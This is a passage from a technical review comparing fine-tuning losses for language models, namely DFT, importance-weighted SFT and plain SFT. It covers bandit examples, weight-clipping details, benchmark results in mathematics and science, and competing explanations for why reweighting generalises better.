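Replacing the filter in the SFT bound with a general reward gives reward-weighted regression, an RL method that Qin and Springenberg trace to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and to later work by Peters and Schaal. Le Roux added the free distribution q in *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016). Le Roux worked at Criteo, an advertising company that could release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days but gathered about a billion samples with each one, so the aim was to improve the policy several times using one batch of data. The procedure maximises the bound, sets q to the resulting policy and repeats. Each repetition approximates a new round of data collection by reweighting the existing samples, which works until the importance weights become too erratic.

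A companion paper, *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016), applies the bound to ordinary classification, where no reference policy exists. It weights each example by the probability that an earlier copy of the model gave to the correct label. Refreshing that copy after every step gives the DFT update for a single token. Le Roux considered this version brittle because badly classified examples produce near-zero gradients, a problem that Zhang and Sabuncu later encountered.

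Le Roux instead refreshed the weights at intervals, and tested the method on linear classifiers. On Covertype, a large two-class dataset, the error rate fell from 36.3% with the usual log loss to about 32.9%, whether the weights were refreshed 10 times or 1,000. On another dataset, Alpha, where the classifier soon overfitted, refreshing made no difference. Le Roux expected the largest gains from models too small to fit their data. Wu and colleagues argue nearly the opposite for DFT, which they present as a cure for overfitting.

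*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats DFT as one choice of q in the same framework. It proves that DFT has a tighter bound than SFT, but also finds that the model drifts because nothing holds it near its original distribution. DFT and iw-SFT agree if every answer was equally likely under the reference policy, as Pang and He assumed for GOLD.

### Two arms with an even-handed reference

Qin and Springenberg illustrate their method with a bandit, which in RL is a task with one choice and an immediate reward. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the right arm always gives 1. The reference policy pulls each arm equally often. Out of 100 pulls, the filter keeps 25 successes from the left arm and 50 from the right. A policy trained on these with SFT reproduces their proportions, so it pulls the right arm two-thirds of the time. Its expected reward is 1/3 × 0.5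 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the reference policy.

Let d(a) be the share of arm a in the filtered data, and let q be an up-to-date copy of the policy. The direction in which iw-SFT moves the policy is:

Σ d(a) · [π(a) / π_ref(a)] · ∇log π(a) = Σ [d(a) / π_ref(a)] · ∇π(a), summed over both arms

The share d(a) is proportional to how often the reference policy pulled arm a, multiplied by the arm's success rate. Dividing by π_ref(a) leaves only the success rate, so iw-SFT maximises the expected reward itself and learns to pull the right arm every time, which earns a reward of 1. Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded samples. The information comes from π_ref, which shows how often each arm was pulled. For example, 25 successes mean a 50% success rate after 50 pulls but a 100% success rate after 25.

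DFT leaves out the division and moves in the direction Σ d(a) · ∇π(a), which favours the arm that is more common in the data. That is also the right arm in this bandit, so DFT reaches the same answer and the example does not distinguish the two methods.

### A reference that prefers the worse arm

Changing one number separates them. Suppose the reference policy pulls the left arm 80% of the time.

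| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, π_ref | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Success rate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of filtered data, d (coefficient in DFT) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| d / π_ref (coefficient in iw-SFT) | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The left arm now supplies two-thirds of the successes, only because the reference policy chose it so often. SFT matches these proportions and earns 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. The iw-SFT coefficients are still in the ratio of the arms' success rates, so exact iw-SFT still settles on the right arm. DFT settles on the left arm and earns 0.5, less than the reference policy's 0.6.

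Training is easier to follow if we split it into rounds, as Hu's analysis of DFT does. In each round, we keep the loss weights fixed and train the policy to the optimum for those weights. Both methods start from the reference policy.

| Rounds | iw-SFT: pulls right | iw-SFT: reward | DFT: pulls right | DFT: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 11% | 0.56 |
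| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 6% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.83 | 3% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.90 | 2% | 0.51 |

The first round of iw-SFT is plain SFT, since every weight is 1. Each later round halves the odds of pulling left, as training on fresh data from the improved policy would, whereas DFT doubles those odds every round. Any positive weights give a lower bound, so DFT has one too, but its reward still falls.

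Wu and colleagues distinguish DFT from iw-SFT on the ground that DFT rests on an exact equivalence between the SFT gradient and a policy gradient, while iw-SFT rests on a bound. The equivalence holds for any dataset, good or bad, because the reward is for reproducing the answers in the dataset. Qin and Springenberg make the stronger assumption that the data came from a known policy and passed a filter. Under that assumption, their weight can distinguish a good answer from one that is merely common.

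But the denominator has to be right. If we take the data from the 80% policy and divide by 0.5 for each arm, the coefficients become 1.33 for left and 0.67 for right, and iw-SFT also settles on the left arm and earns 0.5.

### How the algorithm computes the weight

Training involves three sets of parameters: the model itself, the fixed reference model and the lagged copy q. For each token of a demonstration, the program takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under q and under the reference. It passes these log-ratios through a limiting function g, adds the results over the whole answer and takes the exponential:

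w = exp(g(ρ₁) + g(ρ₂) + … + g(ρ_T)), with ρ = log q − log π_ref for each token

The program then runs an ordinary SFT step, multiplying the loss on each answer by w. After a set number of steps, it copies the model's current parameters into q.

Without a limiting function, the weights would be useless on long solutions. If training raised the probability of every token by 1%, a 5,000-token solution would have a weight of about 4 × 10²¹. Qin and Springenberg describe two ways to limit the weights. The first clips each token's ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8, then clips the weight of the whole answer to a second range. The second multiplies every log-ratio by a constant k. With k = 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, the weight is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 for this solution. With k = 0, the method is plain SFT.

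Such limits can lower the reward, as the second bandit shows. For the policy to pull right every time, the weight on the right arm must reach 1/0.20 = 5. With a ceiling of 1.8, the policy settles at pulling right 72% of the time and earns a reward of 0.86, between the 0.67 of SFT and the 1 of exact iw-SFT.

For their main language-model run, Qin and Springenberg give the limiting function as g(x) = 0.1 × clip(x, 0.2, 1.8). If x is the log-ratio, as in their algorithm, this can't work as intended. All log-ratios start at 0 and the clip raises each to 0.2, so every token adds 0.02 to the exponent of the answer's weight. A 1,000-token answer would start with a weight of about 5 × 10⁸ and a 2,000-token answer with about 2 × 10¹⁷. The longest of the eight solutions in a batch would then supply nearly all the gradient, regardless of its quality.

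The numbers make more sense as limits on the ratio itself, 1 ± 0.8, which is how Qin and Springenberg describe their per-token clipping. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they treated the numbers as limits on the importance weights. Under that interpretation, the role of the factor 0.1 remains unclear. The training code, which the GitHub account emmyqin released as *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)*, is a safer guide than the printed formula for anyone repeating the experiment.

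### The same three tokens under both methods

The example "Whence x =" shows how differently the two methods treat unlikely tokens. Suppose some training has raised the three probabilities as follows, with the starting model as the reference.

| Token | p at the start | p now | DFT weight | Token ratio, p now / p at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whence | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
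| = | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

DFT still gives "Whence" almost no weight. In iw-SFT, all three tokens share the product of the ratios, which is 3.3 before any limits are applied. Qin and Springenberg also tried a per-token version, in which "Whence" would get the largest weight of the three, 1.8 after clipping. DFT uses a token's current probability, while iw-SFT uses how much the probability has grown since the start of training, so iw-SFT does not share DFT's tendency to learn mostly from tokens the model already finds likely. However, iw-SFT reinforces itself in another way, because answers the model has begun to learn gain weight and then influence training more.

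### From the bandit to reasoning traces

The main experiment used 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a stronger model. The set comes from *s1* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model on it alone. Qin and Springenberg call the dataset S1.1K and say Google's Gemini Flash produced the solutions. However, according to simplescaling (2025), the account that publishes the s1 models and data, version 1.1 kept the original questions but replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek's r1.

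In either case, the starting model did not write the solutions. Qin and Springenberg could not obtain Gemini's probabilities, so they looked for a substitute among models with about 32 billion parameters. These models gave the dataset similar total log-probabilities but differed in which next tokens they ranked most likely. They chose the starting model, which keeps all the ratios near 1 early in training. If r1 wrote the solutions, they could in principle have computed the correct denominator, because r1's weights are public, but r1 is a much larger model to run.

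The substitution does not affect the argument for plain SFT, where π_ref appears only in a constant. For iw-SFT, it repeats the mistake from the end of the second bandit example. The objective is still a lower bound on the reward, but the bound no longer becomes exact as q approaches the model's distribution, and the weights no longer separate an answer's quality from its frequency.

A more basic difference is that the bandit's filter chose among several pulls of the same machine, while this dataset has only one solution per question. Its curators selected 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 59,000 for quality and diversity. For a single question, the ideal policy is to reproduce the one solution, whatever positive weight it gets. The weights can affect only which solutions the model learns first and which have more influence when they pull shared parameters in different directions. These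 effects may well help, but the bandit provides no evidence that they do.

### Results on mathematics and science

Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for up to five passes through the 1,000 solutions, using the training settings from the s1 project. They also took the plain SFT scores from that project, whose s1.1 model was trained from the same base model. Budget forcing, a technique from s1, extends a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

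| Model (accuracy in %) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain SFT (s1.1) | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Plain SFT with budget forcing | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, per-token weights | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, whole-answer weights | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. With so few problems and a true success rate near 60%, a single score has a standard error of about nine points. The gain over plain SFT is seven questions on GPQA Diamond and two on MATH500. Compared with SFT plus budget forcing, iw-SFT answers one more question correctly on GPQA Diamond and three fewer on MATH500.

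Qin and Springenberg's model card for the trained model also reports results on the first of the two 2025 AIME exams. iw-SFT solved 8 of the 15 problems (53.3%) and s1.1 solved 9 (60.0%). simplescaling obtained the s1.1 score with budget forcing. Over both years, iw-SFT solved 28 of 45 problems and s1.1 solved 26.

The per-token version solved one fewer AIME problem than the whole-answer version and matched plain SFT on GPQA Diamond. These are single runs, so they can't establish which version is better. In an outside test by Zhu and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, per-token iw-SFT scored 17.6% on AIME 2024, against 22.1% for plain SFT.

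Qin and Springenberg also report that their model gains nothing from budget forcing. They suggest that the weighted objective helps the model learn more from the training data, making extra thinking at test time unnecessary. They tested this on an earlier version of the model with slightly different limits on the weights. Budget forcing did not help plain SFT on AIME 2024 either, where s1.1 scored 56.7% with and without it. The only sizable contrast is on GPQA Diamond, where budget forcing added three points to s1.1's score.

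### Graded data and robot control

For datasets with scores instead of pass/fail labels, Qin and Springenberg set several thresholds and define the reward as the number of thresholds an example exceeds. In practice, they merge the sets of examples above each threshold, so with thresholds at the top 10%, 5% and 2%, an example in the top 2% appears three times. They call plain SFT on the merged data SFT(Q), and the version with importance weights iw-SFT(Q).

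The researchers also tested both on recorded runs of simulated robots, where the theory fits much better. The recordings include failures as well as successes, and the researchers estimated π_ref by first training a policy to imitate all of them. On mixed-quality recordings of a two-legged walker, the benchmark score was 58.8 for SFT, 66.2 for SFT(Q) and 75.8 for iw-SFT(Q). The corresponding scores were 79.0, 84.9 and 85.0 for a hopping robot, and 35.1, 39.3 and 40.9 for a running one. On recordings of expert policies, the three methods scored about the same.

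In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to handle objects in a set order, SFT scored 45.6, SFT(Q) 58.2 and iw-SFT(Q) 61.8. The 3.6-point gap between the last two is smaller than the standard deviations over three runs, which were between 4 and 9 points, so most of the reliable improvement came from counting the better examples more often. Importance weights gave a clear further gain only for the walker. Qin and Springenberg tuned the smoothing and the update rate of q separately for each robot, and used far stronger weights for the walker than for the others.

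## Why should reweighting improve generalisation?

The derivations of DFT and iw-SFT do not explain the gains on their own. The RL argument for DFT leads to a whole-answer loss from which the model learned almost nothing, and the argument for iw-SFT needs reference probabilities that its language-model experiment lacked. The literature offers four explanations, mostly for DFT. First, plain SFT may take damagingly large steps on unlikely answers. Second, the reweighted loss may be a closer stand-in for the expected reward. Third, unlikely tokens in demonstrations may be mostly noise to a capable model. Fourth, reweighting may sharpen the model, making it more consistent at what it could already do. The evidence supports the last two much better than the first two, which come from RL theory.

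### Exploding gradients

Wu and colleagues attribute excessively large gradients to the weight 1/π, but the gradient of NLL with respect to any single logit is at most 1 in size. The gradient vector over all the logits has a length of at most √2, or about 1.41, however unlikely the demonstrated token is. If that token has a probability of one in a million, the gradient on its logit is only about 1% larger than if it had a probability of 0.01. The step from logits to parameters is the same for every loss, so it does not reintroduce the factor of 1/π.

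Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates on one model in each of their settings. Between 0.000001 and 0.0005, performance did not change notably with any of the losses they studied. If plain SFT failed because its steps were too large, lower rates should have prevented the failure.

The RL interpretation has another gap. It shows that DFT optimises a reward for copying the demonstrations, but a model that memorised every training answer would get the maximum reward and also have an NLL of zero. With one demonstration per prompt, SFT and DFT therefore share the same ideal solution, and any difference in generalisation must come from the path training takes and when it stops.

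Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics with 1 − p, the equivalent of the DFT loss, gave the training tokens a higher mean probability than training with NLL did. By this measure, DFT fits the training data more closely than NLL, so a looser fit does not explain why it generalises better.

### A tighter bound on the reward

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats SFT and DFT as two choices of the distribution q in the bound behind iw-SFT. Plain SFT uses the reference model's distribution. Whole-answer DFT multiplies each demonstration's frequency in the data by the model's current probability for it, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

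The paper's theorem states that the DFT bound is strictly tighter than the SFT bound whenever the model gives different probabilities to different demonstrations. Let X be the model's probability for a demonstration drawn from the data, and let c be the share of the reference model's answers that earn a reward. The proof compares two quantities:

SFT: c · average(log X)

DFT: c · average(X log X) / average(X)

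The DFT quantity minus the SFT quantity equals c · Cov(X, log X) / average(X). Since log X rises with X, the covariance is positive unless X is constant.

However, these quantities are only parts of the bounds. The proof drops the terms that stay fixed during a training step. Dropping them does not change the direction of the step, but the terms differ between SFT and DFT, so they affect which bound is tighter.

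Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer A 50% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 40%. Before training, the model is identical to the reference.

| | Expected reward | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities in the proof, before training | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| Full bounds, before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Full bounds, once A is at 90% and B at 5% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

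The SFT bound is exact at the start, so no other bound can be tighter there. DFT's bound is tighter later in this example, but the theorem's condition does not guarantee this.

The same paper argues that the DFT bound loosens as training proceeds. DFT gives more weight to answers to which the model already assigns high probability. This raises their probability further, so training depends on less and less of the data. According to the paper, the bound is exact only when the model gives every demonstration the same probability, so it moves further from the true reward as these probabilities become more unequal. In the example, however, the gap narrows from 0.19 to 0.03, so the bound does not always loosen. The model does drift under DFT, though. In the paper's tests on medical questions, DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than the paper's own method did, which adds a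 KL anchor.

The empirical support is weak. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses final accuracy as a proxy for tightness, citing medical scores of 33.44% for SFT, 42.03% for the anchored method and 42.25% for DAPO, an RL algorithm. This is circular, because tightness was supposed to explain accuracy. DFT, the method the theorem is about, scored 25.97% in the same comparison, below both SFT and the untrained model (31.38%). The theorem also concerns weights on whole answers, whereas DFT's gains come from token-level weights.

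### Unlikely tokens as noise

A capable model already predicts most of a worked solution. Many of the tokens it fails to predict may be arbitrary wording, odd formatting or mistakes, and those tokens provide a large part of the training signal under NLL. If training on them is what hurts generalisation, leaving them out should work as well as DFT.

Li and colleagues tested this by training four models for one pass over 67,000 NuminaMath solutions with each of three losses: NLL, 1 − p, and NLL that skips every token whose probability is below 0.2. The scores are average@16 over the five mathematics tests that Wu and colleagues used.

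| Model | Untrained | NLL | NLL, skipping p < 0.2 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

Skipping unlikely tokens gave at least 94% of the improvement over NLL that 1 − p gave, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it beat 1 − p by 1.65 points. About four-fifths of that lead comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so the two losses are best treated as equal.

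This is hard to explain if DFT works by cancelling the inverse-probability weight, as in the RL account. The thresholded loss improves generalisation just by removing the least likely tokens. Every token it keeps has the same gradient as in plain SFT, including the 1/p weight, so the loss is still five times as steep at a probability of 0.2 as it is near 1.

The exact shape of the weighting also matters little. In the family of losses (1 − p^α)/α, which approaches NLL as α goes to 0, accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose until α was about 1 and then stayed roughly level up to α = 10. The results therefore don't favour α = 1, the value that follows from the RL derivation, over larger values.

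In a further ablation on the same model, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning, then trained only on those above or below a chosen percentile. They tested NLL, 1 − p, and log(1 − p), which puts the most weight on tokens the model is already sure of. With all three losses, training on only the least likely tokens sharply reduced accuracy, while training on only the most likely 10% beat plain SFT on all tokens. The least likely 10% caused most of the damage in plain SFT.

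The success of training on the top 10% of tokens is surprising if the aim is to teach mathematics. Before training, this model gave more than 80% of the tokens a probability above 0.55, so it must have given the top tenth probabilities close to 1. Those tokens contain almost no new information about how to solve a problem. Their gradients under NLL are tiny, but the AdamW optimiser rescales small gradients, so the model still changes. It could learn the expected format, or give even higher probabilities to outputs it already favoured. The result supports the claim that unlikely tokens do harm, but it also suggests that part of the gain has little to do with the content of the demonstrations.

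Li and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of science facts and common sense with short, unambiguous answers. They trained on 5,000 questions, first with the original labels and then with some labels altered.

| Accuracy after training (%) | Clean labels, NLL | Clean labels, 1 − p | Noisy labels, NLL | Noisy labels, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
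| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

NLL is better on clean labels and far worse on noisy ones, as the noise explanation predicts. But the drop is suspiciously large. Both models scored above 80% before training, and 27% is close to guessing among four options. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small, and a model that minimises NLL reproduces the label frequencies, so a few random errors should leave the right answer the most likely one. Either the altered labels followed some pattern or the training went wrong.

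### How much noise does it take?

Li and colleagues also prove that, at the first instant of training, the loss 1 − p improves a strong model faster than NLL does, and a weak model more slowly. Improvement here means a rise in the probability that a token sampled from the model is correct. They analyse gradient flow, which means training in infinitely small steps.

The assumptions are demanding:

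- Each context has one right token and one label, which may be wrong.
- Training moves the logits independently of one another, without the interactions that shared parameters cause in a real network.
- A weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- For a strong model, the probabilities of the right token and the label add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and enough cases lie between 0.55 and 0.95 to leave room for improvement.
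- For the strong model, enough of the labels are wrong.

The 70% figure is realistic for mathematics. In the four models above, 73% to 81% of the training tokens had a probability over 0.55 before training. The last assumption matters most, as a small example shows.

DFT scales each NLL update by the label's probability, so the update helps less when the label is right and does less harm when the label is wrong. Suppose a strong model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong label 0.01, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The table shows how fast training initially changes the right token's probability.

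| Label in the data | NLL | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Right (p = 0.9) | +0.0091 | +0.0082 |
| Wrong (p = 0.01) | −0.0899 | −0.0009 |

With perfect labels, NLL is slightly better than DFT. DFT is better once about 1% of the labels are wrong, and above about 9% the average NLL step makes the model worse. If this accurately describes a strong model, DFT would work better even on a fairly clean dataset.

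For a weak model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every label has a probability of 1/50,000, so DFT learns 50,000 times more slowly than NLL. NLL does better unless nearly every label is wrong. The exact limit on the share of wrong labels is the same as in Zhang and Sabuncu's result for image classifiers.

The theorem is therefore a mathematical version of the noise explanation, and a strong model alone is not enough to favour DFT. The OpenBookQA results support this, since NLL performed better on clean labels even though both models were already good at the task. Li and colleagues class the clean version as model-weak and the noisy version as model-strong, so in that experiment the classification depends on label noise rather than the model's ability.

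The conditions as printed also exclude NLL and DFT, the pair of losses that the theorem was meant to explain. The difference between the two losses' weights, which is 1 − p for this pair, must be less than a constant c for labels with p up to 0.55 and more than a constant d for labels with p between 0.55 and 0.95, and c must be less than 10d. But 1 − p approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so c is at least 1. It falls to 0.05 as p rises to 0.95, so d is at most 0.05 and 10d at most 0.5. The conclusion can still hold, as the example shows, but the proof does not establish it for this pair.

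### Sharpening what the model already knows

The fourth explanation is based on how DFT changes a model's token probabilities. Wu and colleagues compared these on the training set before and after fine-tuning. Plain SFT shifted the whole distribution upwards, mostly by raising the probabilities of the least likely tokens. DFT split the distribution into two peaks, with more tokens than before in both the highest and the lowest bins. Models trained with RL methods showed the same pattern much more weakly.

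The tokens in the lowest bin after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Wu and colleagues compare this to teaching students to concentrate on concepts rather than common connectives. A simpler interpretation is that wording varies most freely at these points, and DFT tends to settle on one option, as with "so" and "hence" in the earlier example. When a demonstration uses a different option, the model then gives that token a very low probability.

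In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) followed this process during training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and sorted the response tokens of 64 held-out examples into five equal groups by their original probability. The median probability fell towards 0 in the lowest groups and soon rose almost to 1 in the highest. The cause is a feedback loop in which a likely token gets a large weight, training makes it more likely, and its weight grows again. Plain SFT produced a weaker version of the same split, so DFT amplifies a tendency that SFT already has.

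The target distribution behind the DFT loss shows why DFT does so little to correct this. When a model learns to match a target distribution Q by minimising cross-entropy, the gradient on each token's logit is the model's probability minus the target's. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* runs this backwards. Any token-level loss with a gradient g on the logits has an implied target:

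Q = p − g, for every token in the vocabulary

A loss that multiplies −log p by a fixed weight w between 0 and 1 trains the model toward a mixture of the demonstrated token, with weight w, and the model's own current distribution, with weight 1 − w. The second part produces no gradient because the model already matches it. In DFT, w equals p, so the demonstrated token's target probability is 2p − p², as in the earlier table. When the token is unlikely, the target is almost entirely the model's existing prediction.

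The paper interprets the weight as trust in the demonstrated token. A low p may mean that the token is a poor label, or that the model lacks the knowledge the demonstration was meant to supply. DFT treats both cases the same way, which is one reason to expect trouble on unfamiliar tasks. Calling both cases "noise" hides the difference between them. Replacing the model's own share of the target with a distribution partly drawn from a teacher model raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.94% to 38.05%. The model therefore evidently has something to learn at low-p positions, even if the demonstrated token may be a bad target there.

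If DFT mostly sharpens a model, the model should solve familiar problems more reliably without solving many new ones. Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, helps test this. Wang and colleagues report both measures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over the five mathematics tests.

| | Average@16 | Pass@16 | Average@16 divided by pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.95 | 64.12 | 0.33 |
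| Plain SFT | 23.54 | 55.52 | 0.42 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 | 0.67 |

The last column is roughly the success rate per attempt on problems that the model can solve at all. DFT doubled this rate, but the share of problems the model could solve fell by ten percentage points. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 12 of the 30 problems at least once, and the DFT model solved four. Wang and colleagues also found that, after DFT, the model gave almost all the probability to a single next token at a large share of positions. DFT's score also improved less than those of the other methods as the number of attempts increased, up to 64.

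Plain SFT lost nearly as much coverage as DFT did, but its reliability improved little. Sharpening therefore describes the difference between DFT and SFT well, but it does not explain why both lose coverage on this data.

### Telling noise from sharpening

These two explanations are hard to separate because both predict a gain from ignoring unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues kept the down-weighting but removed the feedback loop by taking DFT's weights from the frozen starting model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average@16 from 35.89% to 39.65% and pass@16 from 53.86% to 68.62%, above the untrained model's 64.12%. These results favour the noise explanation. The loop cannot be the source of DFT's gain if removing it makes the gain larger, and greater consistency alone would not explain why the model solved more problems than it did before training. The evidence from Qwen3-8B-Base is weaker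 because average@16 hardly changed, and pass@16 rose by six points but stayed below the untrained model's.

Training on a model's own answers points the other way. Suppose the data at some position consists of tokens drawn from the model itself, with no filter. The average gradients, written as directions of ascent, are:

SFT: Σ p · ∇log p = Σ ∇p = 0

DFT: Σ p · ∇p = ½ ∇Σ p²

When the model already matches the data, plain SFT's average update is zero, but DFT still increases Σp², summed over the whole vocabulary. This sum is the probability that two tokens drawn independently from the model are the same. Increasing it sharpens the model's distribution without using any information from the demonstrations.

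Wu and colleagues ran a filtered version of this experiment. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Plain SFT on these answers gave an average of 23.97%, and DFT gave 35.43%. The model wrote all the answers, so odd human phrasing could not have caused the gap. Noise could still have contributed, because a correct answer can contain a harmless slip, but sharpening is a much more direct explanation.

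If noise is the main cause, DFT's advantage should shrink when the demonstrations improve. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* compares NuminaMath with OpenR1-Math, which Wu and colleagues describe as a higher-quality dataset.

| Advantage of probability weighting over SFT (points) | NuminaMath | OpenR1-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +11.2 | +12.9 |
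| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +16.2 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +13.5 | −8.4 |

Only the largest of the three models behaves as the noise explanation predicts. The reversal needs confirmation, because the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 32.20% with probability weighting on OpenR1-Math, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 39.00%, and one poor run could produce such a low score.

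The most informative missing comparison is between DFT and plain SFT on mathematics at lower sampling temperatures, and it would take little compute. The mathematics scores from Wu's and Li's experiments come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours likely tokens and so sharpens any model without training. If DFT's advantage is mostly sharpening, the SFT model should catch up as the temperature falls. If training on unlikely tokens has damaged the SFT model's knowledge, it should stay behind even at temperature 0, where decoding always picks the most likely token. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the losses at temperature 0 in their medical tests, but the subject differed as well as the temperature, so that result doesn't show which explanation holds for mathematics.

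## How large are the gains in mathematics, and do they grow with model size?

In mathematics, DFT's lead over plain SFT ranges from about 1 to 17 points, depending mostly on the base model and the solutions used for training. The lead is largest for Qwen2.5-Math models, which were heavily pretrained on mathematics, and smallest for LLaMA models, which solve few of the test problems after either kind of training. Within the Qwen2.5 families, the lead does not grow between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters in most published scores, although one research group reports steady growth up to 32 billion.

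### The main experiment

Wu and colleagues trained five base models with SFT and with DFT on 100,000 NuminaMath problems with worked solutions. Both methods used batches of 256 solutions, at most 2,048 tokens per example, and a learning rate of 0.00005 (0.00002 for LLaMA-3.1-8B). Each trained model answered every test problem 16 times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The scores below are average@16 accuracy in per cent, averaged over MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

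| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT | iw-SFT | DFT minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 2.26 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | 6.87 | 4.69 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 | 14.81 | 8.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | 30.28 | 13.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 | 39.60 | 13.53 |

DFT beat SFT on every test with every model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it led by 6.1 points on AIME 2024 and by 13.5 to 18.9 points on the other four tests, so the gains extended to harder problems.

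Wu's paper also reports DFT's gain over the untrained model as a multiple of SFT's gain. According to the table, the multiple is 7.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (5.9 in the paper's text), 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (3.8), 2.2 for DeepSeekMath-7B (1.6), 1.9 for LLaMA-3.1-8B (1.9) and 1.7 for LLaMA-3.2-3B (1.4). The four errors in the text understate DFT's advantage, but the multiples are a poor measure in any case. They are large for the Qwen models mainly because SFT gained only about two points there.

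DFT also raised scores quickly. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it passed SFT's best score within 10 to 20 training steps, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 solutions, and peaked on most tests within 120 steps. A few thousand short solutions are unlikely to teach a model that much new mathematics, so the early gain probably comes from sharpening or from learning the expected answer format.

### Where iw-SFT wins and where it falls below SFT

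iw-SFT scored higher than DFT on only one of the five models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 39.60% to 37.15%. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 account for all of that lead. These two tests have 70 problems between them but make up two-fifths of the average. iw-SFT was ahead by 7.9 points on AIME and 6.1 on AMC, while on the other three tests taken together DFT was slightly ahead.

On LLaMA-3.2-3B, iw-SFT did worse than plain SFT, with an average of 2.26% against 3.24% and a MATH500 score of 5.13% against 8.65%. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, its average was half a point higher than SFT's, but it did worse on Minerva Math. On AMC 2023, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 7.34% after iw-SFT and 5.16% after SFT. Wu's paper says iw-SFT did worse than SFT there, but the SFT score it quotes, 8.28%, belongs to DeepSeekMath-7B.

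These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the importance weights. Wu and colleagues used the same settings for SFT and DFT, but took those for iw-SFT from Qin and Springenberg's paper, except that they cut training to one pass. The optimiser settings could therefore explain part of any gap between iw-SFT and the other two methods, whichever scored higher.

The gap between DFT and iw-SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is also uncertain. DFT scores 31.58% in the main table but 30.67% in another table in the same paper, for what appears to be the same set-up. Its AMC 2023 score is 38.13% in the main table and 33.75% in the other. DFT's lead over iw-SFT is therefore 1.3 or 0.4 points, depending on the table.

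The experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's own correct answers fits the theory behind iw-SFT much better, because the starting model generated the data. iw-SFT scored 31.86% there, about eight points above plain SFT but 3.6 points below DFT, even though the setting should have favoured iw-SFT.

### Other groups' results

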